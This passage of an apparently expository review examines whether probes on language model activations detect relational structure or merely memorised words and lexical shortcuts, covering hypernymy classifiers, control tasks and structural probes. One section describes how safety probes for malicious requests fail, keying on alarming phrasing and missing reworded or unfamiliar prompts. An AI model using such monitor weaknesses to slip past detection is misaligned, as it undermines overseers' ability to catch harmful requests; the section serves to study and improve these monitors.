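# Memorisation and generalisation in probing: has a probe found relational structure or a lexical shortcut?

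## What a probe measures and how it can succeed without the structure

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. As it processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers that people cannot read directly. Probing is one of the main methods for finding out what information those numbers contain. A researcher freezes the language model, collects the numbers it computes for many example texts, and trains a much smaller model, called a probe, to predict some property of each text from them. If the probe predicts well, researchers usually conclude that the language model represents the property.

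That conclusion can be premature, especially when the property is a relation between things. Suppose a text describes a family and a probe correctly identifies who is whose mother. The language model may have built something like a family tree from the text. Or the probe may have memorised certain pairs of names, or relied on Amelia usually being a woman's name. This problem is as old as probing itself. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review, traces the method to two studies from 2015, which used static word vectors. A separate method such as GloVe learns these vectors from corpus statistics, giving each word a single vector that is the same in every context.

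### From tokens to activations

A modern language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token in a table called the embedding matrix (*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, 2024). The matching row is the token's vocabulary embedding, a fixed vector that *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?* (2026) describes as carrying no context information on its own. For example, "Amelia" gets the same vector whether the sentence describes her as a mother or a daughter.

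Context enters layer by layer. Each layer adds two things to a token's vector:

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

The attention part consists of several "heads". According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), these retrieve relevant information from the vectors of earlier tokens and add it to the current token's vector. The feed-forward part transforms each token's vector separately. A token's vector at a given layer is its activation, also called its "representation" or "hidden state". In "Amelia is the mother of James", attention can add information from both "Amelia" and "mother" to the vector for "James".

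In a model that generates text from left to right, the activation at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. If a sentence begins with "Amelia", the activation there is the same however the sentence ends, so a probe that correctly predicts "mother" from that activation alone cannot have read the relation. Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026), in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, avoid this problem by adding a closing question that lists the entities, such as "Who are James, Joseph, and Amelia?", and reading the activations there. They give a different reason for adding the question, which is that related names tend to appear close together in a description and a list in fixed order stops the probe from exploiting this.

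### Training and scoring a probe

For each training text, the researcher records an activation at a chosen layer together with the correct answer, and fits a classifier to these examples. The simplest classifier is a linear probe. It multiplies every number in the activation x by a learned weight, sums the products and adds a constant:

score = w · x + b

A score above zero means one answer and a score below zero means the other. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) points out that such a probe registers only movement along the direction w. Larger probes replace the weighted sum with a small neural network, and some recent systems use a second language model. "Decoder" covers all of these, including the linear probe.

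Relations involve at least two entities, so the target is a relational graph, such as a family tree, in which typed, directed relations join a set of entities. Direction matters because Amelia being the mother of James does not make James the mother of Amelia. One way to find the graph is to look for a relational geometry, an arrangement of the entity vectors in which distances or directions match the relations. The Polar Probe of Diego-Simón and colleagues takes this approach. It learns a linear map after which the distance between two entity vectors should indicate whether a relation holds, and the direction from one to the other which relation it is.

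The researcher scores the probe on examples held out of training. The score is hard to interpret alone. Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. The score depends on the probe and the dataset as well as the language model, so changing the probe or the dataset can change the score even if the language model stays the same.

### Four routes to the right answer

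A probe that receives activations for "Amelia is the mother of James" and correctly answers "mother" could have reached that answer in at least four ways.

The language model may have computed the relation from context, which is what people usually want a relational probe to show. In that case, attention brought the relevant words together, the layers produced a representation that marks Amelia as parent and James as child, and the probe reads that representation. The probe's answer should then change for "Amelia is the daughter of James", even though the names are the same.

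Alternatively, the probe may have memorised answers for particular words or pairs it saw in training. If Amelia was the mother of James in every training example, the probe needs only to recognise the two names. Shuffling the relations, so that Amelia is James's mother in one tree and his sister in the next, makes a stored answer much less useful but doesn't remove the problem entirely. Diego-Simón and colleagues worry that their probe might learn some relations "by heart", for example by tying "plane left of ball" to one particular dimension of the activation. In that case, the language model may well have computed where the plane is, but the probe has learned each pair separately and nothing general about "left of". Control tasks, which give words random labels that a probe can learn only by heart, measure how easily a given probe memorises.

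The name may also give part of the answer. A lexical shortcut is a property of a single word that predicts the label even if the relation is ignored. The family trees of Diego-Simón and colleagues have six relations (mother, father, daughter, son, sister and brother). Someone who knew only that Amelia is a woman's name could rule out three of them and, if all six were equally common, would guess right one time in three instead of one in six. This partial shortcut is easy to miss because it raises the score without producing the near-perfect results that would arouse suspicion.

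Finally, the probe may have worked out the answer itself. Activations generally preserve a good deal about which words the text contained, so a powerful enough probe could recover "Amelia", "mother of" and "James" and do the parsing on its own. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) raises the concern that larger probes may "learn the task", so that a high score reflects the probe's competence. Many researchers prefer linear probes because these can do so little by themselves. Pimentel and colleagues, whose argument Belinkov reviews, instead recommend using the most complex probe available to estimate how much information the activations contain. The two positions suit different questions. The words of the sentence already contain the relation in full, so showing that the information is present somewhere in the activations shows very little. It is more interesting to test whether the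 language model has put the relation into a form that a simple probe can pick up, which requires limiting what the probe can do.

Even when a probe reads a relation computed from context, the language model may not use that relation. The evidence in Belinkov's review is mixed. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for subject-verb agreement to adjust activations, and the language model then did better on sentences that test agreement. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as parts of speech from the activations and found that a high probe score for a property did not necessarily mean that removing it would greatly reduce the model's performance.

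### What a held-out test leaves open

An ordinary held-out test evaluates the probe on texts it has not seen. This catches a probe that has stored whole sentences, but it may not catch much else, because researchers usually draw the training and test texts from the same source, with the same names and phrases in both. For example, Diego-Simón and colleagues trained on 30 family trees, each with 20 different descriptions, and tested on 50 new trees, but every name in both sets came from a single pool of 13.

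An out-of-distribution test changes a chosen aspect of the texts. For a relational probe, the three obvious options are to replace the entity names, to replace the relation wording (for example, "leftward of" where the training texts had "left of"), or to remove the domain prompt, which is the introductory text that describes the kind of structure to the language model. Each change disables only the shortcuts that depend on what changed. New names stop a probe from relying on memorised names, but it can still use gender as a shortcut if Emily replaces Amelia and Daniel replaces James.

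Another check, the untrained-model baseline, changes the language model instead of the text. It is the score of the same probe trained on vectors from a language model with random weights. Such a model has learned nothing, but a probe can still use its vectors because each word has a distinct one. Belinkov cites several studies in which probes decoded a significant amount from random features. A high baseline therefore suggests that the score comes from memorisation or from the decoder's own computation.

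The table sets out what one would expect if each explanation were the whole story. Real probes probably combine several.

| Source of the right answer | New texts, same names | New names | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model computed the relation | High | High | Near chance |
| Probe memorised names or pairs | High if pairs keep their labels | Near chance | Can be high |
| Name gives part of the answer | Above chance | Above chance if the new names share the cue | Above chance only if the probe learns the cue name by name |
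| Decoder worked out the answer | High | Can be high | Can be high |

Diego-Simón and colleagues found scores near zero when they trained the Polar Probe on a randomly initialised version of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. This is good evidence that the probe cannot extract these graphs from just any large collection of vectors. It is weaker evidence against the probe relying on information carried by the names themselves. Training gives a model its ability to combine words in context, but it also puts gender into the vocabulary embedding of "Amelia", and random weights remove both. One can separate the two by training the probe on the trained model's vocabulary embeddings, because anything it recovers from them cannot have come from the sentence.

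### When the label is harm

The same ambiguity affects probes that developers use for safety. Google DeepMind has deployed probes in its public Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are attractive because they add little computation, since the language model computes the activations anyway. But Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that probes trained on short inputs did not generalise well to long ones, and that they had to design new kinds of probe to handle long inputs.

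In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) asked what probes for malicious requests detect. They trained classifiers on the last token's activation in models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Accuracy exceeded 98% on held-out prompts from the same datasets but fell to between 0 and 43% on two unfamiliar collections of malicious prompts. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases, with no access to the language model, also scored mostly above 95% on the familiar data.

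Wang and colleagues then tested the probes on harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process", which is about stopping a computer program. The probes wrongly flagged 40 to 80% of them. The researchers also replaced the dangerous part of malicious prompts and kept the phrasing, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. On one of the prompt collections, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B classified only 21% of these rewritten prompts as harmless. When the researchers paraphrased the same harmless content, the probe classified 96% as harmless. Only the phrasing had changed, so this seems the most direct evidence that the probes relied on phrasing.

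The collapse on unfamiliar malicious prompts is harder to interpret. Those collections contain no harmless prompts, so a score near zero means that the probe classified almost every prompt as harmless, which could happen because its cut-off was in the wrong place. Tsatsos found that a cut-off that caught 90% of unsafe prompts in one benchmark caught only 19 to 34% of toxic prompts in another. Yet the same kind of probe could still rank the second set to some extent. Its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, was 0.67 to 0.84, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC does not depend on a cut-off, so a misplaced cut-off cannot explain the result in *The Illusion of Intent*, a 2026 paper on similar probes. There, the AUC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 once the researchers removed the most predictive words, which means that the remaining cues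 led the probe to score most harmless prompts above malicious ones.

The language models may still have had a concept of harm. When Wang and colleagues asked three of them to classify the prompts directly, accuracy was at least 96.5% on every dataset tested. The probes had learned an easier signal that was enough to separate the training data. Better training data can help. Tsatsos trained probes on prompts that use the same alarming words in safe and unsafe questions, and tested each probe on an entire group of such prompts held out of training. These probes reached an AUC of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. On the second benchmark their lead shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and they flagged 29 to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous.

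Some probes hold up better than word-based classifiers when the wording misleads. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a request needs outside information, whether it needs a calculation or other processing, and whether it changes anything in the world. They then wrote queries with deliberately deceptive cues, such as a question about a report titled "Current Stock" that already contains the figure it asks for. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probes got all three labels right for 60.5% of these queries, compared with 36 to 39% for two word-based classifiers and one built on sentence embeddings. The probes had scored 94% on the main test set, so misleading words still reduced their accuracy by about a third.

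## Word-pair classifiers that learned one word instead of the relation

Word-based shortcuts were a problem for relational classifiers well before anyone probed large language models, and the earliest clear case involved word pairs rather than sentences. In the early 2010s, several groups trained classifiers to detect hypernymy, the relation between a category word and a word for something in that category, such as "animal" and "cat". Detecting hypernymy is useful for tasks such as question answering. *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan, 2016) gives the example of a system that must know Tom Cruise is an actor to answer "which actors are involved in Scientology?"

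The classifiers received only a static word vector for each of the two words. No text stated the relation, so a correct answer had to come from what the vectors retained about the contexts in which each word usually appears. Reported scores were high, but Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015) concluded in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?* that the classifiers had mostly learned whether the second word is a typical category name.

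### Why a linear classifier cannot compare the two words

Classifiers usually took a pair of word vectors as a single input, either by concatenation or as a vector difference. Concatenation joins the vectors for the first word, x, and the second word, y, end to end. Vector difference is y − x, an idea that comes from analogies. The vector for "Paris" minus the vector for "France" should cancel what is specifically French and leave something like "capital of", so it should resemble "Helsinki" minus "Finland".

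With a linear classifier, the two inputs give these scores:

concatenation: score = u · x + v · y + b

difference: score = w · y − w · x + b

In both cases the score is the sum of a contribution from the first word, a contribution from the second, and a constant, so "animal" contributes the same amount whatever word it is paired with.

In a constructed example, a classifier trains on dog–animal and cat–animal, both labelled correct. It learns a contribution of +3 for "animal", +0.5 each for "dog" and "cat", and a constant of −1, so both pairs score 2.5. Even if "screen" contributes −0.5, screen–animal scores 1.5 and the classifier accepts it.

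Better weights cannot fix this in general. Because the contributions simply add up,

score(dog, animal) + score(hammer, tool) = score(dog, tool) + score(hammer, animal)

If the classifier accepts both correct pairs, the left side is positive, so at least one of the wrong pairs must also score above zero. Levy and colleagues identified the same problem in support vector machines, which classify a new pair by its similarity to training pairs. When the machine is linear and each pair is represented by concatenating its two word vectors, that similarity compares the new pair's first word with the training pair's first word, and likewise for the second words, but never compares the new pair's two words with each other.

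### Memorising "animal"

Levy and colleagues tested this on five datasets, some of which included looser relations than hypernymy, such as flu causing fever. They first trained a classifier that received only the identity of the second word, with no information about its meaning. It could succeed only by lexical memorisation, their term for learning that a particular word in a particular position strongly indicates the label. On BLESS, a widely used dataset, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.960, and the score stayed the same when they added the word vectors. F1 combines precision, the share of accepted pairs that are correct, with recall, the share of correct pairs that the classifier accepts.

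To rule out memorisation, they then used a lexical split. They divided the vocabulary at random into training words and test words, trained only on pairs of training words, and tested only on pairs of test words. They had to discard pairs with one word from each group, which removed about half of each dataset.

The table gives F1 scores under both arrangements. In the last two columns the classifier has never seen any of the test words.

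| Dataset | Random split: identity of second word | Random split: identity plus vectors | Lexical split: vector of second word | Lexical split: best classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kotlerman 2010 | 0.346 | 0.437 | 0.375 | 0.408 |
| BLESS 2011 | 0.960 | 0.960 | 0.637 | 0.665 |
| Baroni 2012 | 0.638 | 0.802 | 0.663 | 0.774 |
| Turney 2014 | 0.644 | 0.747 | 0.649 | 0.696 |
| Levy 2014 | 0.302 | 0.370 | 0.324 | 0.324 |

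The comparison between the last two columns is more informative than the large fall on BLESS, from 0.960 to 0.665. In four of the five datasets, a classifier that ignored the first word came within five points of the best one. Deciding whether a dog is an animal requires the word "dog", so that classifier's score did not come from the relation. On two datasets, all the trained classifiers did worse than a simple measure of similarity between the two vectors.

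The most direct test recombined words from the correct pairs in the test set to make mismatched pairs, such as banana–animal. A classifier that had learned the relation should accept the original pairs and reject the mismatched ones. Across all the datasets and settings, the rate of wrongly accepted mismatches was about 0.935 times the recall, so a classifier that accepted 80% of the correct pairs would typically accept about 75% of the mismatched ones.

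In *HyperLex*, Vulić, Gerz and colleagues (2016) found the same pattern with graded judgements. They asked people to rate from 0 to 10 how far one thing is a type of another, then trained two linear models to predict the ratings from the two words' concatenated vectors. People rated mammal–animal 10.0, plant–animal 0.13 and rib–animal 0.35, but one model predicted 7.14, 6.95 and 6.94. In effect, it had one rating for "animal" and adjusted it slightly for the other word.

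The vectors may never have contained the relation. When Levy and colleagues looked at which features of the second word counted most, they found traces of phrases like "animals such as dogs". The vector for "animals" records that "such" often comes right after it, and the vector for "dogs" records that "such" often comes two words before it. Neither records that the two words appeared in the same phrase. Levy and colleagues also built a classifier that used the similarity of the two words. The rate of accepted mismatches fell to 0.618 times the recall, but overall performance improved only slightly.

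### How far scores fall on random pairs and new words

Later studies tried other relations and larger datasets. Vylomova, Rimell and colleagues (2015), in *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read*, trained a linear classifier on vector differences to tell nine relations apart. With training and test pairs that could share words, its F1 score was 0.94 for both hypernymy and collective nouns (as in "army" and "ants") and 0.99 for the part-whole relation.

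Every pair in this test had one of the listed relations, and the classifier only had to choose which. Recognising the kind of word in one position may be enough to make that choice, so even scores this high may not show that the classifier had learned the relations.

The researchers therefore also tested the classifiers on a set in which half the pairs were random. Precision for the whole–part relation was only 0.14, which means about six out of seven accepted pairs were wrong. The past-tense classifier accepted the pair "turn" and "took", although "took" is the past tense of "take".

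To fix this, they added wrong pairs to the training data. Some were correct pairs in reverse order, and others combined the first word of one pair with the second word of another, much like Levy and colleagues' mismatched pairs. Precision for whole–part pairs rose to 0.98, while recall fell from 0.99 to 0.80. For collective nouns, precision rose from 0.28 to 0.92, but recall fell from 0.95 to 0.25. Training on wrong pairs also helped when the researchers split the vocabulary to limit memorisation. These classifiers were non-linear, so the additive constraint did not apply to them. Still, random pairs are an easier test than mismatched ones, because most contain a word that doesn't suit its position, and a classifier can reject those without considering how the two words relate.

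Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan used a much larger dataset of 70,679 pairs, 28,295 of which remained after the lexical split. They also gave the tuning set its own vocabulary, because Levy and colleagues had tuned their classifiers on pairs drawn from the training vocabulary, which favours settings that encourage memorisation. The best classifier using only word vectors scored 0.746 on a random split and 0.637 on a lexical split.

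Another result in the same study suggests that memorisation does not explain the whole 11-point drop. One version of the researchers' system, HypeNET, used only the grammatical paths connecting two words in Wikipedia sentences, with placeholders replacing the words themselves. This version had no vectors for the two words and so could hardly memorise them, yet its score fell by almost as much, from 0.761 to 0.660. The researchers attribute this to over-generalisation. On the random split, the system learned specific patterns such as "X is a Y published", which suits magazines. On the lexical split, it learned only the general pattern "X is Y", which also fits "chocolate is a big problem". The lexical split had also cut the training set from 49,475 pairs to 20,335, and less training data can hurt any classifier. A drop on new words is therefore weak evidence of memorisation unless the training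 sets are of similar size.

### New words from a familiar region

A steady score on a lexical split does not prove that a classifier learned the relation, just as a drop does not prove that it memorised words. In *Hypernyms under Siege*, Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg (2016) repeated the lexical split with larger training sets. They discarded only about 30% of the pairs and used roughly 90% of the rest for training, whereas Levy and colleagues had split the remainder equally between training and testing. This time performance "did not decrease dramatically". The classifiers also did well on a dataset in which each word appears only once in each position, where memorised words should help little.

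So the classifiers had learned something that applied to new words. *Hypernyms under Siege* suggests that it may have been a region of the vector space where typical category names lie. In BLESS, for example, "device" was a training word and "appliance" was a test word. The two words occur in similar contexts, so their vectors are close together. A classifier that has learned to accept pairs ending in "device" will tend to accept pairs ending in "appliance" too, but it is still relying on only one word in each pair.

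To find out how much the classifiers depended on such properties, the researchers added 139 mismatched pairs, such as rifle–animal and salmon–weapon, to the ordinary BLESS test. The best classifier wrongly accepted 121 of them. Its average precision, which measures how well it ranks correct pairs above incorrect ones, fell from 0.995 to 0.575. Average precision rose from 0.818 to 0.882 for a measure based on the similarity and overlap of the two words' contexts, which used no training on labelled pairs.

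Testing on unseen words doesn't necessarily remove the shortcut, because they can carry it too, just as an unfamiliar name can still indicate gender. A lexical split prevents a classifier from memorising an answer for "appliance", but the classifier can still use the fact that "appliance" looks like a category name.

Vu and Shwartz (2018), in *Integrating Multiplicative Features into Supervised Distributional Methods for Lexical Entailment*, tried to prevent this by holding out whole topics. For example, a classifier might be trained on every topic except one and then tested only on pairs from that topic. They also gave some classifiers an extra input, the element-wise product of the two word vectors, which lets even a linear classifier respond to how well the two words match. The table shows F1 scores for linear classifiers choosing among the six relation labels in BLESS, including "random".

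| Test on BLESS | Second word only | Both words, concatenated | Both words plus products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.844 | 0.838 | 0.895 |
| Lexical split | 0.699 | 0.706 | 0.745 |
| Held-out topic | 0.709 | 0.699 | 0.770 |

The classifier that saw only the second word did no worse on a held-out topic than on the lexical split. This is partly because the second word's part of speech helps identify the relation whatever the topic. In BLESS, attributes are adjectives and events are verbs. The concatenation classifier labelled cloak–good as an attribute, apparently because "good" is an adjective. With the products added, it correctly labelled the pair as random.

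The products helped in all three tests, most of all on ROOT09, a dataset deliberately built to include mismatched pairs. There, the F1 score on a random split rose from 0.659 to 0.846. But the products mainly add information about similarity. In BLESS, the average similarity was 0.14 for random pairs and between 0.28 and 0.43 for pairs with a real relation, so the products make it easier to spot unrelated words. They are less obviously useful for a pair like rib–animal, where the words are related and the second is a category name, but a rib is not a kind of animal.

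### When a word's usual role is useful

Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan object that the lexical split is too strict for practical purposes, because a system in use will often meet a new pair in which it has already seen one or both words separately. If "animal" has been a category name in thousands of earlier pairs, that is a good reason to expect it to be one again, and a system that ignores this loses useful information. They suspect that pairs in which both words are new are too rare to justify training on a lexical split.

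Adding word vectors to the path-based version of HypeNET raised its F1 score from 0.761 to 0.901 on the random split, where the test words had appeared in training, but only from 0.660 to 0.700 on the lexical split, where they had not. The lexical split's smaller training set may account for some of the difference. These results are a strong argument for using information about individual words in a practical system, especially one that also has sentences connecting them. They don't show whether the vectors represent the relation, because a test of that needs to exclude the 14-point gain on familiar words. *Hypernyms under Siege* similarly argues that knowing how likely a word is to be a category name is valuable in practice, but that a classifier cannot rely on it alone.

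## Syntax probes tested with random labels and nonsense words

Word-pair classifiers received no sentence, so any correct answer had to come from the words themselves. A probe on a language model's activations is harder to judge, because an activation carries information about both the word and its context. Much of the work on separating these two sources concerns grammar. The simplest grammatical property to probe for is a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. The dependency tree is a more relational target. It links each word in a sentence, except the root, to the word it depends on. In "dogs chase cats", both nouns depend on "chase". This is a relational graph, like a family tree, but someone who saw the three words in a random order could still guess most of it.

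### Random labels and selectivity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks, which keep the language model and probe design but replace the real labels with random ones.

The random-label test for part-of-speech tagging used the same 45 tags as the real task. Each distinct word in the vocabulary was assigned one tag at random, with common tags more likely to be drawn, and kept that tag wherever it occurred, whatever its role in the sentence. If "dog" drew the adverb tag, it counted as an adverb in every training and test sentence. A new probe was then trained on these labels and tested on held-out sentences.

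Grammar is no help with this task, because the tag for "dog" reveals nothing about the tag for "cat". The probe has to recognise each word from its activation and recall the tag that went with it in training. If a word did not occur in training, the probe can only guess. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as the gap between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

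Another control task covered dependency links, where the probe has to identify the word that each word depends on. Each distinct word was randomly assigned one of three rules: always attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

The table shows results for the first of two contextual layers in ELMo, an early language model that processes sentences in both directions. The simplest probe for links is bilinear, meaning it multiplies the two words' activations together and so can compare them.

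| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity | Real links | Random links | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or bilinear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Network, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Network, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

The linear probe and the one-layer network are equally accurate on real tags, but the network got 92.8% of the random tags right, compared with 71.2% for the linear probe. On links, the network did slightly better with the random rules than with real grammar. A version with a much smaller hidden layer still scored 97.2% on real tags, while its score on random tags fell to 80.6%, so the original network had far more capacity than tagging requires.

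A high control score shows that a probe could have memorised the real labels, not that it did. Hewitt and Liang found more direct evidence in the probes' mistakes. The one-layer network frequently tagged words like "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural proper nouns instead of singular ones, and the linear probe did this much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the network detected the plural ending and the proper name separately and combined them itself, in which case it was doing some of the tagging that researchers would have credited to ELMo.

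### Which layer is better at grammar?

Earlier studies had found that probes tag words more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang got the same result, but found that selectivity was higher for the second layer. They also tested a version of ELMo with untrained contextual layers. The scores are for the linear probe, and the random-tag column is calculated from the other two.

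| Activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained contextual layers | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| First layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Their explanation is that the first layer is closer to the original word vectors, so a probe can more easily identify the word. This helps greatly with tagging, because most words usually have the same part of speech each time they appear. The second layer makes the word harder to identify, so a probe that still reaches 96.6% accuracy probably relies more on something the model has computed. Accuracy alone would suggest that the second layer adds almost nothing over untrained layers, since the difference is 0.3 points.

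The reversal is less clear for dependency links. The bilinear probe's accuracy fell from 89.7 on the first layer to 84.5 on the second, while its selectivity barely changed, from 6.7 to 6.2. Easy access to the word should distort the comparison most for part of speech, which depends heavily on the word itself.

### Matching the control to the shortcut

Control tasks are still in use, and recent versions show that the choice of random labels matters. *Knowing Before Answering*, a 2026 paper on a probe with three possible answers, shuffled the labels across individual examples, and accuracy fell to chance (0.332). This check can expose errors in the experiment, but it shows little about memorisation, because a label drawn separately for each example has no connection with the words in it. Even a probe that had memorised every training example would fail on new ones. Hewitt and Liang's labels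 are learnable because each word keeps the same label wherever it appears.

A probe may also use a shortcut that doesn't depend on particular words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that separate successful from failed activations taken from a model's step-by-step reasoning. Such a probe could score well by learning that success is more common at some positions in the reasoning than at others. The researchers shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, so that a control probe could learn only each position's success rate. On average, the real probes' AUC was 0.284 higher than the controls' with Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.263 higher with Qwen 2.5 7B. For family relations, it would be better to assign each pair of names a fixed random relation than to give each name a random label, which would not test whether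 a probe can memorise pairs.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, argues that its linear probe needs no control task because the probe is tested only on words absent from its training data. Like a lexical split, this prevents the probe from storing an answer for each test word. But the probe can also use regularities shared by the training and test words. For instance, longer words tend to contain more of any given letter, so a probe that learned only word length could still beat chance.

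Selectivity can even be negative for a property that a model represents. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, tracked linear probes throughout the training of two Pythia models. Selectivity was below zero at every stage for the length of a word's dependency link and the word's depth in the tree, both of which depend strongly on context. The probes could decode a word's identity from its activation more easily than either property, so they did better on the random labels than on the real ones. Selectivity still rose steadily during training, which suggests the models were learning something about both properties.

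### Whether memorisation should count against a probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the whole approach. They ask why a good probe should be bad at memorising, when knowing a language involves memorising a great deal, most obviously its words. They also point out that control tasks are unlike real language, since "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but always has the same tag in a control task. The ideal solution to a control task is therefore a lookup table that returns the tag each word had in training and guesses the most common tag for new words.

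They prefer to measure how much context adds. They trained one probe on activations from BERT, a language model that reads the whole sentence at once, and another on static word vectors from fastText. They then estimated how much uncertainty about the tag each probe left. For English, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. Static vectors reduced it to 0.39 bits and BERT reduced it to 0.23, so context removed only another 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. BERT did better than static vectors in only five of the eleven languages tested. On naming the type of dependency link between two words, BERT did better in all eleven, but by 12.2% at most.

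These results suggest that part of speech is a poor test of whether a model uses context, because the word alone usually determines the answer. Memorising words is therefore a reasonable way to do the task. This defence of memorisation is weaker for relations that a text has just introduced. The names Amelia and James don't imply that Amelia is James's mother, so a probe that has memorised this answer has learned only a fact about its training set.

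In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) learned a sequence of vectors to place before the text so that the language model GPT-2 would produce the label itself, without a separate probe. They compared this method with two ordinary probes, on both the trained GPT-2 and a copy with random weights.

| Method | Trained: real tags | Trained: random tags | Random weights: real tags | Random weights: random tags |
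|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Network probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

Prompting ranks worst by selectivity on the trained model, at 19.8 points compared with 40.8 for the linear probe, but best by the untrained-model baseline. On a model with random weights, prompting scored 13.1 on real tags, barely above the 12.6 from always choosing the most common tag, which suggests that prompting can learn very little by itself.

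The two measures disagree because a control score depends on the model as well as the probe. All three methods did worse on random tags when GPT-2 had random weights, so training must have made words easier to tell apart. Hewitt and Liang had found the opposite with ELMo, where memorising was easiest from the untrained version. This is probably because they kept ELMo's word vectors and randomised only the layers above them, whereas Li and colleagues randomised the entire model. An untrained-model baseline is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which weights were randomised.

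### Removing the answers a probe could have memorised

A more direct approach is to delete the test items that a probe could label from memory. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, did this for 17 datasets used in edge probing, a group of tests in which a probe labels a word, a phrase or a pair of phrases from their activations. They removed every test item that also appeared in the training data with only one label. For example, if "Google" was always labelled as an organisation in training, a probe could label it correctly without any context.

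The table shows accuracy for a linear probe on BERT before and after the removal. The "before" figures are calculated from the reported percentage falls.

| Task | Items removed | Trained BERT: before | Trained BERT: after | Random weights: before | Random weights: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (Penn Treebank) | 97% | 97 | 83 | 66 | 25 |
| Type of name (CoNLL 2003) | 87% | 97 | 88 | 83 | 54 |
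| Type of dependency link (English Web Treebank) | 38% | 76 | 69 | 46 | 33 |
| Whether two words are linked (English Web Treebank) | 42% | 70 | 67 | 66 | 63 |
| Relation between two nouns (SemEval) | 3% | 56 | 55 | 23 | 22 |

For part of speech, the trained model's lead over the random model grew from 31 points to 58. Earlier studies had often found that trained and random models scored about the same, so some researchers concluded that the probes were learning the tasks by themselves. Ray Choudhury and Kalra attribute much of that similarity to repeated test items. On 11 of the 17 datasets, the random model lost more accuracy than the trained one.

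The larger lead does not show that the trained model used context, because a trained vocabulary embedding may already encode that an unfamiliar word is a noun.

Results hardly changed on the most relational of these tasks, deciding whether two words are linked at all. On the Penn Treebank version, the probe even did slightly better when RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, had random weights rather than trained ones. This may be partly because Ray Choudhury and Kalra averaged the activations of the two words. A linear probe could therefore only add up a contribution from each word, like the linear word-pair classifiers, and could not compare the two directly. A probe with a hidden layer did better with trained BERT, reaching 79% on the English Web Treebank, but it also reached 73% with random weights.

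### The structural probe

The structural probe, which John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced in 2019, does compare the words. It looks for a relational geometry in which words that are close in the dependency tree have activations that are close together. *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020) gives the formula for the distance between words i and j:

distance(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

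Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the activations, and B is a matrix that the probe learns. Multiplying by B keeps some directions in the activations and shrinks or discards others. The double bars mean the length of the resulting vector, which the formula squares. Training adjusts B so that the distance between any two words is as close as possible to the number of links between them in the tree.

In "dogs chase cats", "chase" is one link from each noun, and the nouns are two links apart. Suppose that the activations had only three numbers each:

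- dogs = (3, 5, 7)
- chase = (2, 5, 1)
- cats = (2, 6, 4)

A matrix B that keeps the first two numbers and drops the third would give the right distances:

- dogs to chase: (3 − 2)² + (5 − 5)² = 1
- chase to cats: (2 − 2)² + (5 − 6)² = 1
- dogs to cats: (3 − 2)² + (5 − 6)² = 2

Joining the closest words first, and skipping any link that would complete a loop, recovers the tree. This gives the links dogs–chase and chase–cats. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) proves that a full set of correct distances always determines the tree. But the tree has no directions. "Cats chase dogs" has the same distances, so the structural probe's distances do not show who is chasing whom. The later Polar Probe addresses this limitation.

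There are also few trees to choose from. Five words can form only 125 trees without directions or labels, and some of these are much more common than others. Adding directions and the 36 types of link in one widely used scheme raises the number to just over a billion. Guessing common shapes is much less likely to succeed when a probe has to recover the directions and link types too.

### Replacing words with nonsense

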